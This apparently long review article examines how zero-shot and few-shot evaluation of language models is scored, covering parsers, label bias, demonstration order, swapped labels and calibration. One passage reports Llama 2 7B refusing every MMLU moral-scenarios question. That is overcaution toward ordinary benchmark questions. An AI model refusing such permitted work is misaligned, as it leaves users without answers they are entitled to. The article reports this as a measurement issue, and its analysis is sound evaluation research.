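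The results for instructions combined with demonstrations look suspicious. Llama 3.1 8B scored 72.7% on SST-2 with instructions alone and 72.6% in the combined condition, and it scored 50.8% on AG News in both. The probabilities of the label words barely changed either. Adding demonstrations to the bare prompt raised the AG News score by 71 points, so it seems likely that the demonstrations were missing from the combined prompts. This is an inference from the numbers, but it makes the combined results weak evidence about whether demonstrations help once a prompt has clear instructions.

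### Labels the model would almost never write

Likelihood scoring has the opposite fault, because it picks a label even if the model would almost never have written any of the labels. The table below shows the total average probability of the label words for the base Llama 3.1 8B model.

| Task | Bare prompts | Bare prompts with demonstrations | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2.5% | 27.7% | 52.6% |
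| MMLU | 7.5% | 42.1% | 21.5% |
| AG News | 0.055% | 41.2% | 32.5% |

With a bare AG News prompt, the labels get less than 0.1% of the model's probability, and likelihood scoring ignores the rest. In Pecher and colleagues' own results, accuracy is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, which contradicts their argument that choices between such small numbers are more or less random. They divided the prompts into those that gave the labels more probability than average and those that gave them less. On AG News, the bare prompts in the two groups scored 75.0% and 65.9%. The instruction prompts gave the labels hundreds of times more probability but scored only 65.7% and 56.2%.

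Instructions also lowered the likelihood scores of the other two base models on AG News, and lowered that of Llama 3.2 3B on SST-2 from 82.6% to 77.6%. A model can therefore still rank the labels correctly when it gives them little probability. But among prompts of the same kind, more probability on the labels went with higher accuracy in all 18 combinations of base model, task and prompt type. The correlation between label probability and accuracy was 0.76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.53 for Llama 3.2 3B and 0.34 for Llama 2 13B.

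Some of the likelihood scores almost certainly come from the model giving the same answer to every question. One method in the comparison adds a string of "unknown" tokens to the prompt. With it, the base version of Llama 3.2 3B scored 50.92% on SST-2 for all ten bare prompts and all ten instruction prompts, which is the score for always answering "positive". The tuned Llama 2 13B scored 49.08%, the score for always answering "negative", on every bare prompt with chat markers. Its scores with chat markers were also identical across prompts on AG News (24.65%) and MMLU (22.2%).

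Pecher and colleagues don't describe these as constant answers, so this too is an inference. The average label probabilities are consistent with it, since "positive" was the more probable word in the first case and "negative" in the second. In a results table, such scores look like poor classification.

The researchers also looked for the right answers inside the models. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct label from the layer's activations, the numbers it passes to the next layer. Probes on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt, only slightly worse than with demonstrations. Accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell to about chance in the last layers. But Llama 2's probes got worse much earlier, and on MMLU they stayed near chance in every layer.

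Pecher and colleagues conclude that bare prompts do little harm to a model's internal processing and that the problem arises in the final layers. The middle-layer results support the first conclusion, although a probe learns from labeled examples and may use information that the model itself doesn't use.

The drop in probe accuracy in the last layers is harder to interpret. Like the probe, likelihood scoring is a linear classifier on the last layer's activations, apart from a rescaling that doesn't change which word scores highest. For Llama 3.1 8B on SST-2, it was right 69% of the time with bare prompts and 85% with instructions. So a useful linear classifier exists at the last layer, and if a probe performs at chance there, its training didn't find that classifier.

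### A parser change that moved F1 from 0.256 to 0.785

In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on AG News with 0 to 8 demonstrations. They told the models to respond with only the category name and limited the output to 20 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B's macro-F1 rose from 0.525 zero-shot to 0.865 with one demonstration. Dwivedi and Soni conclude that the model could already classify the articles but needed to see the format.

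That may be right, but its F1 fell back to 0.553 with eight demonstrations, all of which showed the format. The paper has no table of invalid-answer rates for this model, so label bias is also a possible cause. The experiment also covered only 200 articles from one dataset, with one fixed set of demonstrations. A difference of 0.34 is too large to be sampling noise with 200 articles, but another prompt might not produce it.

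For Llama 3.3 70B, Dwivedi and Soni compare two parsers, the programs that extract the label from the output:

| Demonstrations | Invalid answers, original parser | F1, original parser | F1, corrected parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5% | 0.796 | 0.907 |
| 1 | 40.0% | 0.542 | 0.757 |
| 2 | 62.0% | 0.366 | 0.635 |
| 3 | 75.0% | 0.304 | 0.715 |
| 5 | 76.0% | 0.256 | 0.785 |
| 8 | 51.5% | 0.513 | 0.781 |

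According to Dwivedi and Soni, longer prompts led the model to write explanations, and the original parser couldn't find the labels in them. The corrected parser left at most 2% of the answers invalid.

The printed code doesn't fit this account. The example of a missed answer ends with "I would classify this as:" followed by "World" in bold. But the original parser, as printed, looks for each label anywhere in the output and ignores capitalization, so it should have found "World". The example also appears to exceed the 20-token limit.

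Compared with the original parser as printed, the corrected one would catch only additional variants of one label, such as "Science & Technology" for "Science/Technology". With five demonstrations, however, it recovered 74% of all answers. If those had all been "Science/Technology", F1 could not have reached 0.785, because only 25.5% of the articles in the sample belong to that class. The code that produced the original scores was therefore probably different from the printed version, and may have required an exact match. A parser that strict could have lowered the scores this much, but the paper doesn't establish that it did.

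### The first token and the written answer

Many evaluations of instruction-tuned models apply likelihood scoring to the first token of the response, usually a letter such as A or C. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared that letter with the answer the model went on to write. These are five of their six models on MMLU, with a zero-shot prompt that asked for a single letter:

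| Model | Questions with two different answers | Accuracy, written answer | Accuracy, first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 41.0% | 34.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 47.6% | 40.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 55.6% | 53.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6% | 53.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 66.3% | 65.9% |

For Llama 2 7B, the two scoring methods disagreed on half the questions, but their accuracy differed by only 6 points. In many of these disagreements, both answers were wrong, or the questions that only one method scored as correct were offset by those that only the other did. Similar accuracy is therefore poor evidence that two scoring methods record the same answers.

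The first-token method can disagree with a chat model's written answer when the model opens with a word like "Sure", because the method then compares letters that the model was unlikely to write at that point. The two can also disagree when the model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written answers all failed there, while the first-token method still picked a letter each time.

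Even a dummy example can distort the first token. On opinion survey questions, Wang and colleagues showed Llama 2 70B a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", only to illustrate the format. The first-token answer was then C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt just told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), found that written answers also held up better when the questions were altered, except with Mistral, whose first tokens and written answers matched and were about equally robust.

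Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found a larger gap in accuracy. Averaged over their 36 models, MMLU accuracy was 39.9% with likelihood scoring, 59.4% when the models had to write only the final answer, and 62.0% when they could explain first. Most of the gain from written answers therefore appeared even when the models could not write out their reasoning.

Simple programs are bad at extracting answers from written responses. When Wang and colleagues checked extraction methods against hand-labeled survey responses, string matching was right only 55% of the time. Mistral 7B was right 99% of the time after they fine-tuned it on 1,000 labeled responses, but only 35% of the time without fine-tuning or examples.

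*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared three scoring methods with human judgments: pattern matching, label probabilities, and xFinder, a language model trained to extract answers. Pattern matching and label probabilities, the traditional methods, often underestimated what the models could do. xFinder also made systematic errors, such as failing to detect conflicting answers within a response.

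Molfese and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which strict format rules make answers easier to extract but leave less room for reasoning. How much this lowers accuracy depends on the task. In Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues' tests, allowing an explanation raised accuracy by less than 3 points on MMLU, but from 43.1% to 73.6% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. For GLUE-style classification, the loss in accuracy from asking for only a label is probably closer to the MMLU figure.

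### What constrained decoding fixes and what it hides

Constrained decoding makes an invalid answer impossible. At each step, the software gives zero probability to every token that can't lead to an allowed label and rescales the remaining probabilities. Asking for a format in the prompt is much less reliable. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), nine models were given a fixed data format through the prompt only, and 28.2% of their attempts failed strict checks. The failure rate was still 20.0% when the researchers disregarded failures caused only by Markdown formatting around the answer.

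If each label is a single token and the model always takes the most probable one, constrained decoding gives the same answers as likelihood scoring. In the invented SST-2 review, rescaling turns the probabilities of 0.04 for "negative" and 0.03 for "positive" into 57% and 43%. The scorer can now read the answer, "negative", but the bias is unchanged. The result also doesn't show that the model put 93% of its probability elsewhere, or that it would have refused to answer without the constraint.

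Constrained decoding can cause a further error when labels have several tokens, because it selects one token at a time. Suppose the allowed labels are "neutral", "very good" and "very bad", with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. Likelihood scoring selects "neutral". Constrained decoding starts with "very", which has a combined probability of 0.6, and so produces a less probable label.

In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) tried to recover some of the discarded probability. Their method takes the 50 most probable tokens before any restriction and finds those whose embeddings (the vectors that represent them in the model) are very similar to a label's. It then adds their probabilities to that label's score, giving closer matches more weight. In the invented review, if "great" had a probability of 0.20 and "awful" had 0.02, counting both in full would change the answer from "negative"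 to "positive".

They tested the method on two small models, Qwen3 1.7B and Phi-4-mini. On Civil Comments, a dataset of online comments rated for toxicity, it raised Qwen's AUC from 0.784 to 0.882. Removing a constant bias would have left the AUC unchanged, so the discarded words probably carried information about individual comments. The average gap between Qwen's confidence and its accuracy also shrank, from 0.482 to 0.108. But macro-F1 rose only from 0.412 to 0.451, so the method improved ranking and calibration much more than the final labels.

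## What a few solved examples add, and what they distort

A demonstration such as "Review: a solid pedigree" followed by "Sentiment: positive" shows a label word, where the answer belongs, and what kind of text needs a label. It also pairs a particular review with a particular label. Only that pairing could teach the task to a model that can't tell praise from criticism. The other information can help a model that can tell them apart but favors one label word or answers in a form the scorer can't read.

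The meaning of a zero-shot gap therefore depends on which part of the demonstrations closes it. If the label words and layout are enough, the model could already do the task, but if the labels must also be correct, the model may be learning something from the prompt.

### Random labels in place of correct ones

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) changed these parts one at a time. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 16 classification and 10 multiple-choice datasets, though they ran the two largest models on only six of these datasets. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations. They scored each model in two ways, for 12 combinations. The direct method is ordinary likelihood scoring. The channel method instead picks the label that makes the review most probable, so the model never has to predict a label word.

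Replacing the correct labels in the demonstrations with random ones from the same set lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. In a two-class task, about half of the random labels are correct by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried demonstrations with only wrong labels. GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, kept 97% of the benefit of correct demonstrations on multiple-choice tasks. In classification its score dropped by nearly 10%, but it still did better than with no demonstrations.

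Other changes often cost more:

| Change to the demonstrations | Compared with | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels from the task's own set | Correct labels | 0 to 5 points lower |
| Unrelated sentences instead of the task's inputs | Random labels on real inputs | 3 to 16 points lower, with one exception |
| Random English words instead of the label words | Random labels on real inputs | 5 to 16 points lower (direct), 0 to 2 points lower (channel) |
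| Inputs without labels, or labels without inputs | No demonstrations | About the same or worse |

The exception was direct scoring with MetaICL, a model with extra training on few-shot prompts. The difference between the two methods in the third row makes sense, because only direct scoring requires the model to assign probability to the label words.

Min and colleagues conclude that zero-shot accuracy can understate how much a model has learned from ordinary text. They also point out that random labels need no annotation. An evaluator can pair unlabeled reviews with random labels, use them as demonstrations, and get close to the usual few-shot score without giving the model any reliable information about which reviews are positive.

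In some cases, the average loss is small because the models performed near chance even when the examples had correct labels, so random labels could not make them much worse. With direct scoring, three of the models were not significantly better than random guessing on many of the classification datasets.

### When correct labels matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) looked at 17 classification datasets individually and found much larger effects. With direct scoring, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points on average for each additional percentage point of wrong demonstration labels, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The difference reached 80 points for GPT-J on a hate speech dataset, while on some other datasets wrong labels helped slightly. The effect was smallest on tasks that the models could hardly do.

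Accuracy can also stay the same when the underlying probabilities change. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) reports the average log probability of the correct label on nine tasks, over 500 random sets of demonstrations. For Llama-2 70B, random labels lowered it on every task. The drop was only 0.04 on MRPC but 0.51 on SST-2, which multiplies the typical probability of the correct label by about 0.6 (assuming natural logarithms). Random labels did more harm in larger models and longer prompts. Kossen and colleagues think this is partly why Min and colleagues, who used mostly smaller models and never more than 16 demonstrations in their main comparison, saw little effect.

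A more recent experiment, from Krishna Kumar's *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), covers several GLUE tasks. The instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B received eight demonstrations with either correct labels or systematically swapped ones, so that every positive review had the label for "negative" and vice versa. The accuracies below exclude unreadable answers, which made up 12.9% of the zero-shot outputs on AG News and at most 7.1% on the other tasks.

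| Task | Zero-shot | Eight correct demonstrations | Eight swapped demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.4% | 92.5% | 47.4% |
| QQP | 40.6% | 78.4% | 71.6% |
| MRPC | 69.2% | 64.6% | 44.7% |
| MNLI | 60.9% | 77.6% | 58.9% |
| AG News | 76.0% | 85.6% | 43.9% |

QQP has the largest zero-shot gap, and correct labels explain little of it. The zero-shot score is close to the 36.8% that answering "yes" every time would get, so the model may have called nearly every pair of questions equivalent. Demonstrations with swapped labels recovered 31 of the 38 points that correctly labeled ones added. Since every swapped label was wrong, most of the gain must have come from the label words, the layout or the example questions.

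On SST-2, by contrast, correct demonstrations added only 2 points to the model's zero-shot score, while demonstrations with swapped labels lowered it by 43. A model can therefore use the links between inputs and labels even on a task where it has little to learn from them.

Krishna Kumar concludes that models of this size can't learn swapped labels, citing an "override rate" of exactly zero. But that rate would be zero for any model, because it counts only answers that match both the correct label and the swapped one, and no answer can match both. The accuracy figures support the weaker conclusion that this model didn't fully adopt the swapped labels. If it had, it would have scored far below 50% on SST-2, but its answers matched the correct and swapped labels about equally often.

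Some larger models did follow the swapped labels. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), OpenAI's text-davinci-002 averaged 90.3% accuracy with 16 correctly labelled demonstrations per class and 22.5% when the labels were swapped. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31%, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. Instruction tuning seems to have strengthened the model's reliance on the ordinary meanings of the label words. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models with 1.2 to 1.4 billion parameters could also learn swapped labels on one group of tasks, so size isn't the only factor.

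Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, describe two abilities that explain much of this pattern. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the prompt and applying existing knowledge. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. They measured recognition by giving the demonstrations random labels. They measured learning by removing all description of the task and replacing the label words with numbers, letters or symbols, which they reassigned to the classes for each prompt.

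Across 16 datasets, scores with random labels hardly changed with model size or the number of examples. Even the smallest GPT-3 model, with 350 million parameters, scored about 10 points above guessing when given eight examples. Scores with arbitrary symbols as labels rose steeply with both model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 and OPT models needed only 16 examples to match their scores with ordinary labels. Learning was harder on inference tasks than on sentiment tasks.

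Kossen and colleagues found a clear case of task learning. They showed Llama-2 private messages between two of the researchers, which it could not have seen in training, and asked it which of the two had written each one. Its accuracy rose above guessing as the number of demonstrations grew. In this case, success with demonstrations doesn't mean the model could already do the task.

### Demonstrations as evidence about which task is meant

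*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) proposes a mechanism for task recognition. Documents usually stick to a subject and a style, so a model that predicts text well must infer what kind of document the text comes from. It would make the same inference from the examples in a prompt. "Marie Curie was" could continue in many ways, but a nationality is much more likely after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian". Given those examples, GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish".

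In this account, the model's prediction is an average over the tasks that the prompt might represent:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

In an invented example, a model given a bare SST-2 prompt assigns a 5% probability to the task "write positive or negative" and 95% to continuing the text in some other way. Suppose each demonstration is ten times as probable under the labeling task as under the alternative. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the labeling task rises to 34% after one demonstration, 84% after two and 98% after three. The demonstrations make the model more likely to use its knowledge of sentiment without changing that knowledge.

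If this is right, the zero-shot gap should be widest when the prompt leaves the task unclear, and a plain instruction should close much of it. That fits the large rise in the base Llama 3.1 8B model's generation score on SST-2 when the prompt included instructions. Most of the gain should come from the first few examples, and Min and colleagues found little improvement beyond eight. Incorrect labels should do limited harm if the inputs and label words still identify the task. Examples should not help with a task unlike anything in the training data.

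A few demonstrations can also make things worse. Biographies don't normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between examples are misleading evidence about the kind of document. Xie and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of text, the predictions approach the best possible ones as examples accumulate if every rival task θ satisfies

Σ KLⱼ(θ* ‖ θ) > ε_start + ε_delim

The left side adds up, token by token, how strongly an average example favors the intended task θ* over the rival. The right side bounds the misleading evidence from the start of each example and the separator before it. Longer examples increase only the left side, so they should help even when all the extra text is in the inputs.

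Xie and colleagues tested this on artificial text. They trained small models on 1,000 documents generated from five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for which token follows which. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but it stayed flat when all the training documents came from one concept or when the prompts used concepts absent from training. In one setting, a few examples gave lower accuracy than none, but accuracy recovered with more examples.

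The artificial text is far simpler than real language, and the author identification result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the account, because the model could not have learned the two people's writing styles in advance. A looser version could treat telling two writers apart as the familiar task, with the details learned from the demonstrations, but then recognition and learning are no longer clearly different. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) extends the Bayesian approach to large language models.

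Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, makes a less convincing objection. Liu gave four models eight descriptions of animals, labeled with nonsense words such as "foo", "vex" and "orb" instead of "dog" or "cat". The models assigned 42–67% of their probability to the nonsense words and less than 0.2% to "dog", the correct answer. Liu argues that a Bayesian learner would ignore such varied nonsense and fall back on the animal's name. But eight nonsense labels are good evidence that the ninth will also be nonsense, so a Bayesian learner could well give the same answers.

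### Majority label bias and recency bias

The labels in a prompt also affect the answer in ways unrelated to the test item. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 was biased toward the label that appeared most often in the demonstrations (majority label bias) and toward labels near the end of the prompt (recency bias).

They measured both by giving the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 four SST-2 demonstrations and counting its answers on a balanced set of reviews. Prompts with more examples of one label than the other usually produced lopsided answers, but the last example could outweigh the other three. After three positive reviews and one negative one, nearly 90% of the answers were "negative". Two positive reviews followed by two negative ones also produced far more "negative" answers than "positive" ones.

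Majority label bias can make a model less accurate with one example than with none. On DBPedia, which has 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% zero-shot to 25.9% with one example because the model often repeated that example's label.

In the extreme case, every label in the prompt is the same. Liu gave six base models eight demonstrations, all labelled "cat", and then tested them only on descriptions of dogs. Their accuracy was between 0% and 12%, compared with 51–86% after balanced demonstrations. A model that scored 0% here answered "cat" every time, which would score 50% on a balanced test. For Qwen3-8B, one "dog" label among the eight demonstrations raised accuracy from 0% to 42%.

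The models still had the information. Liu decoded the intermediate layers of Llama 3.2 1B and found the correct answer almost 100% of the time in layers 9 to 11, but by layer 14 the preference for "cat" had replaced it. This resembles the earlier probe results, in which middle layers held the right label even when the model's output was wrong.

Instruction-tuned models showed the same effect when Liu left out the chat template. Adding it reduced the gap to 18 points for one Llama model, but the template's effect varied between model families.

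### The same examples in a different order

Because of recency bias, reordering the demonstrations can change the score. Zhao and colleagues took ten sets of four SST-2 examples and tried all 24 orders of each with the same GPT-3 model. Reordering could move accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. The lower score is barely above what a model would get by always giving the same answer, even though the prompt contained the same examples.

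Zhao and colleagues found that biases usually shifted all the output probabilities together, so in the threshold-shift model, changing the order of the examples mostly changes the constant b. Adding more examples didn't reliably solve the problem, since scores still varied a lot with 16 examples.

Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, also found that the order of the examples could make the difference between nearly the best published results and random guessing, at every model size they tested. A good order for one model was not necessarily good for another, so copying an order that suited an earlier model is risky. *Order Matters* (2025) compared the effect of reordering the examples with that of changing them, and again found it difficult to identify an order that works well everywhere.

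Kossen and colleagues observed a related effect when they switched the relation between inputs and labels partway through the prompt. The models relied more on the examples closest to the test question, whereas a conventional learning algorithm would weigh all the examples equally.

### A score of 95% on nonsense questions

A model can also get a high few-shot score by copying labels, if the test answers follow the same pattern as the demonstrations. *ABCD* showed this with 1,000 multiple-choice questions in which the question and its four options were random words. The "correct" answer was arbitrary, so guessing should give 25%. The prompt included five demonstrations of the same kind.

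In each run, the researchers moved the correct answer to a single position throughout. In the run for B, for example, all five demonstrations had the answer B, and so did every test question. A model only had to repeat the letter. These are the average scores of some of the 13 models:

| Model | Average score on nonsense questions |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% |
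| Nemotron-3-Nano | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3% |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, explicitly used the demonstrations' answers in its reasoning. This is sensible if the only clue is a pattern, but the resulting score doesn't measure knowledge of the subject matter.

The paper is inconsistent about the control condition. In the text, accuracy is around 25% when the answers stay in their original, random positions, but in the results table it is 96.3% for GPT-OSS-20B in the column for the original order. The table's averages fit four runs, one for each position, rather than five with a separate run for the original order. The "original" column therefore probably contains one of the runs in which the answers were moved. The copying explanation doesn't depend on this, because random test answers would give the model nothing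 to copy.

The pattern also inflated scores on real questions. On CommonsenseQA, Nemotron-3-Nano averaged 84.8% when the correct answer moved to the same position in the demonstrations and the test question, but 74.1% when only the test answers moved. For Qwen3-14B, the difference was less than 3 points, perhaps because it relied more on the questions.

An unbalanced classification benchmark could produce a milder version of this by accident. On MRPC, where most sentence pairs are equivalent, demonstrations that push a model towards "yes" can raise its accuracy without making it better at comparing sentences. LaMDA-PT's improvement on that task with five demonstrations could be an example.

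### Recent models that do worse with examples

Demonstrations help less when a model already understands the instruction and follows the required format. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compared zero-shot prompts with prompts containing worked solutions, mostly on recent models such as Qwen2.5. Prompts with eight solutions, selected in different ways, usually scored about the same as zero-shot prompts or lower. The solutions mainly affected the format of the output rather than the quality of the reasoning.

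*Absurd World* (2026) tested popular commercial and open models, including reasoning models, on puzzles that change the rules of familiar situations. With zero-shot prompts, the reasoning models got every question right and the others got around 90%. Few-shot prompts consistently lowered the scores. The paper's tentative explanation is that the models were unfamiliar with its style of few-shot prompt, but it has no experiment that tests this. The reasoning models already had perfect scores, so theirs could only stay the same or fall.

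Losses also occur on ordinary classification tasks. In Krishna Kumar's experiment, eight correct demonstrations lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MRPC from 69.2% to 64.6%, below the constant-answer baseline.

Examples can still be useful. *Can Multimodal LLMs See Materials Clearly?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on one set of questions about images of materials rose from 52.17% zero-shot to 73.52% with 16 examples. The examples seemed to distract other models in the same test. Examples have more to explain when a task is specialized, but may mostly introduce distortions when it is familiar and the instruction is clear.

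### When a stable few-shot score is good evidence of ability

A stable score is not enough on its own, because a model that gives the same answer to every question also has a perfectly stable score. GPT-OSS-20B's scores on the nonsense questions stayed between 92.4% and 97.3% wherever the correct answer was.

More importantly, the labels in the prompt must not predict the test item's label. If the evaluator draws demonstrations at random, independently of the test item, a model that ignores the test item can't be expected to score above the share of the largest class, which is 50.92% on SST-2. LaMDA-PT's 92.3% with five demonstrations is therefore strong evidence that it can distinguish positive reviews from negative ones, provided the demonstrations didn't reveal the answers. The nonsense questions broke this condition because their demonstrations and test items had the same answer.

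Choosing similar examples for each test item can also distort few-shot scores. If the training reviews nearest to a positive review are mostly positive, a model could do well by repeating their majority label, and part of its score would then come from the search method. An evaluator can check for this by using the majority label as the prediction and scoring it without the model.

Even one high-scoring order is informative if the independence condition holds. GPT-3's 93.4% on SST-2 came from the best of many orders, so it is a poor estimate of the model's accuracy with an arbitrary prompt. But a model that ignored the reviews could not get close to that score by trying 24 orders. High scores across several random example sets and orders are better evidence, because they show that the ability doesn't depend on a lucky prompt.

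A low few-shot score is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task than a high score is that it can. The 54.3% came from the same GPT-3 model, and an evaluator who had tried only that order of examples might have concluded that the model couldn't classify sentiment.

If random labels in the examples work nearly as well as correct ones, the model probably had the ability before it saw them, and the zero-shot score understated it. If only correct labels work, the model may have learned the task from the prompt, as Llama-2 did with the private messages.

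## Correcting label bias by calibration

Solved examples can shift a model away from its favored label, but they introduce their own biases. Label calibration adjusts the model's label scores without changing the prompt. The evaluator estimates how strongly the model favors each label when there is nothing to classify, then reduces that label's score accordingly.

Zhao and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contextual calibration, which has three steps:

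1. Keep the whole prompt, including any demonstrations, but put a content-free text such as "N/A" where the test input belongs.
2. Record the probability of each label word, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.
3. For every real test input, divide each label's probability by the recorded one and choose the label with the largest result.

Their example prompt has two demonstrations, "Subpar acting." (negative) and "Beautiful film." (positive). With "N/A" as the next input, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, which leaves 38.2% for "Negative". Suppose a real review then gets 58% for "Positive" and 42% for "Negative". The calibrated scores are 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 for "Positive" and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10 for "Negative". The answer changes to "Negative" because the model gives "Positive" a lower probability with the review than with "N/A".

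In the threshold-shift model, this amounts to estimating the constant b as log(0.618/0.382), or 0.48, and moving the threshold there from 0.

How much calibration helps depends on the choice of content-free text. Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities for "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty input, which raised accuracy on SST-2 with one demonstration from 66.5% to 79.0%. Accuracy was 74.2% with "N/A" alone and 69.1% with the word "the". Random strings of letters did about as well as averaging the three inputs.

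### How much of GPT-3's gap was label bias

These are the 2021 accuracy figures for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Each one-shot score is an average over five randomly chosen demonstrations, and TREC is a six-class question classification task.

| Task | Zero-shot | Zero-shot, calibrated | One-shot | One-shot, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBPedia | 22.0% | 59.7% | 79.3% | 85.3% |
| AG News | 43.9% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 77.1% |
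| TREC | 47.4% | 57.4% | 57.7% | 75.7% |
| CB | 30.4% | 48.2% | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| SST-2 | 71.6% | 75.8% | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| RTE | 57.8% | 57.8% | 62.9% | 62.8% |

On DBPedia, one demonstration raised the uncalibrated score by 57 points. Calibration raised the zero-shot score by 38 points, so label bias could explain about two-thirds of the gap. On AG News, the calibrated zero-shot score was higher than the uncalibrated one-shot score, so label bias could explain the entire gap. On SST-2, label bias explains only about a fifth of the gap, unless the model had a bias that the content-free inputs didn't reveal.

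The one-shot scores contain label bias too, so it's also useful to compare the calibrated zero-shot and one-shot columns. The gap between them is 26 points on DBPedia, 19 on SST-2 and 3 on AG News. It includes whatever the model learned from the demonstration, plus any bias that calibration missed.

A large gain doesn't always reveal an ability. CB rose by 18 points, but only to 48.2%, still below its constant-answer baseline of 50%.

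The unchanged RTE score also doesn't prove that the model was unbiased on that task. Holtzman and colleagues used a different prompt and correction, described below, and raised the same model's zero-shot RTE accuracy from 56.0% to 64.3%. But their correction lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter version's accuracy from 55.2% to 48.7%, so it didn't reliably improve results.

### Other ways to estimate the bias

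Most later methods keep the division and change the denominator:

calibrated score of label *y* = P(*y* | *x*) / q(*y*)

With two labels, this is the same as answering "positive" when the log-odds s(x) exceed c = log[q("positive")/q("negative")]. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (Guo and Yuan, 2026) describes these methods as different choices of the threshold c.

| Method | Where q(*y*) comes from | What the evaluator needs |
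|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | The full prompt with content-free inputs | Nothing extra |
| Pointwise mutual information (PMI) | A short string typical of the task | One such string |
| Domain-context calibration | Inputs made of random words from the task's texts | Unlabeled texts |
| Batch calibration | The test items themselves | A batch of unlabeled test items |
| Leave-one-out calibration | The demonstrations, each tested with itself removed from the prompt | Several labeled demonstrations |
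| Normalized contextual calibration | Content-free inputs, with an adjustment for label length | The probability of every label token |

PMI measures how much more probable an answer is after the question than after a short string. Holtzman and colleagues usually use the end of the prompt as this string, such as "because" in a task about causes. The method assumes that the string indicates the task without favoring an answer. It doesn't need a fixed set of labels, so it also works for multiple-choice questions whose options change from item to item.

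Fei and colleagues proposed domain-context calibration in 2023 because a task's vocabulary can itself favor a label. Such a bias might explain why the models that looked for anomalies in computer logs leaned toward "anomaly" on some datasets and away from it on others. "N/A" contains no log vocabulary, so it can't reveal a bias of this kind. The method averages over 20 texts, each as long as a typical input:

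q(*y*) = (1/20) Σₜ P(*y* | random textₜ)

Calibration with random words assumes that the words contain the task's vocabulary but no evidence for a particular class. This assumption is questionable in sentiment analysis, where a single word such as "charming" can be evidence for the positive class.

Reif and Schwartz tested both kinds of content-free input on their 279 tasks. Contextual calibration helped little or not at all, and it often made instruction-tuned models more biased. Domain-context calibration helped considerably with few or no demonstrations, but it mostly failed for instruction-tuned models with eight or more. Reif and Schwartz suspect that placeholders and random words are too unlike the inputs used in instruction tuning.

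Their own method, leave-one-out calibration, uses real inputs. It removes one demonstration from the prompt, asks the model to classify that demonstration's text, and repeats this for each of the others. Removing the demonstration prevents the model from copying its label. The method then averages the probabilities within each true label ℓ, and averages those results across the K labels:

q(*y*) = (1/K) Σ_ℓ [average of P(*y* | *x*ᵢ, prompt without demonstration *i*) over demonstrations with label ℓ]

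Averaging by label stops an uneven mix of demonstrations from distorting the estimate. But the method relies on a handful of demonstrations representing the task well, and it can't correct a zero-shot score because the zero-shot setting has no demonstrations. With 8 or 16 demonstrations, it beat both other methods by a wide margin on performance and bias, but with 4 it often only matched the better of the two. Accuracy still differed considerably between classes after calibration.

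### When "N/A" favors an answer

Content-free inputs are especially problematic for tasks with two texts. QNLI, a GLUE task, tests whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. If "N/A" replaces both the question and the sentence, the two texts match exactly, which may raise the probability the model assigns to "entailment". Calibration would then lower the score for "entailment" on every real item.

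Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) found in *Batch Calibration* that contextual calibration could lower accuracy substantially. With one demonstration per class, Google's PaLM 2-S scored 81.2% on QNLI without calibration, 56.9% with contextual calibration, and 65.6% when calibrated with random words.

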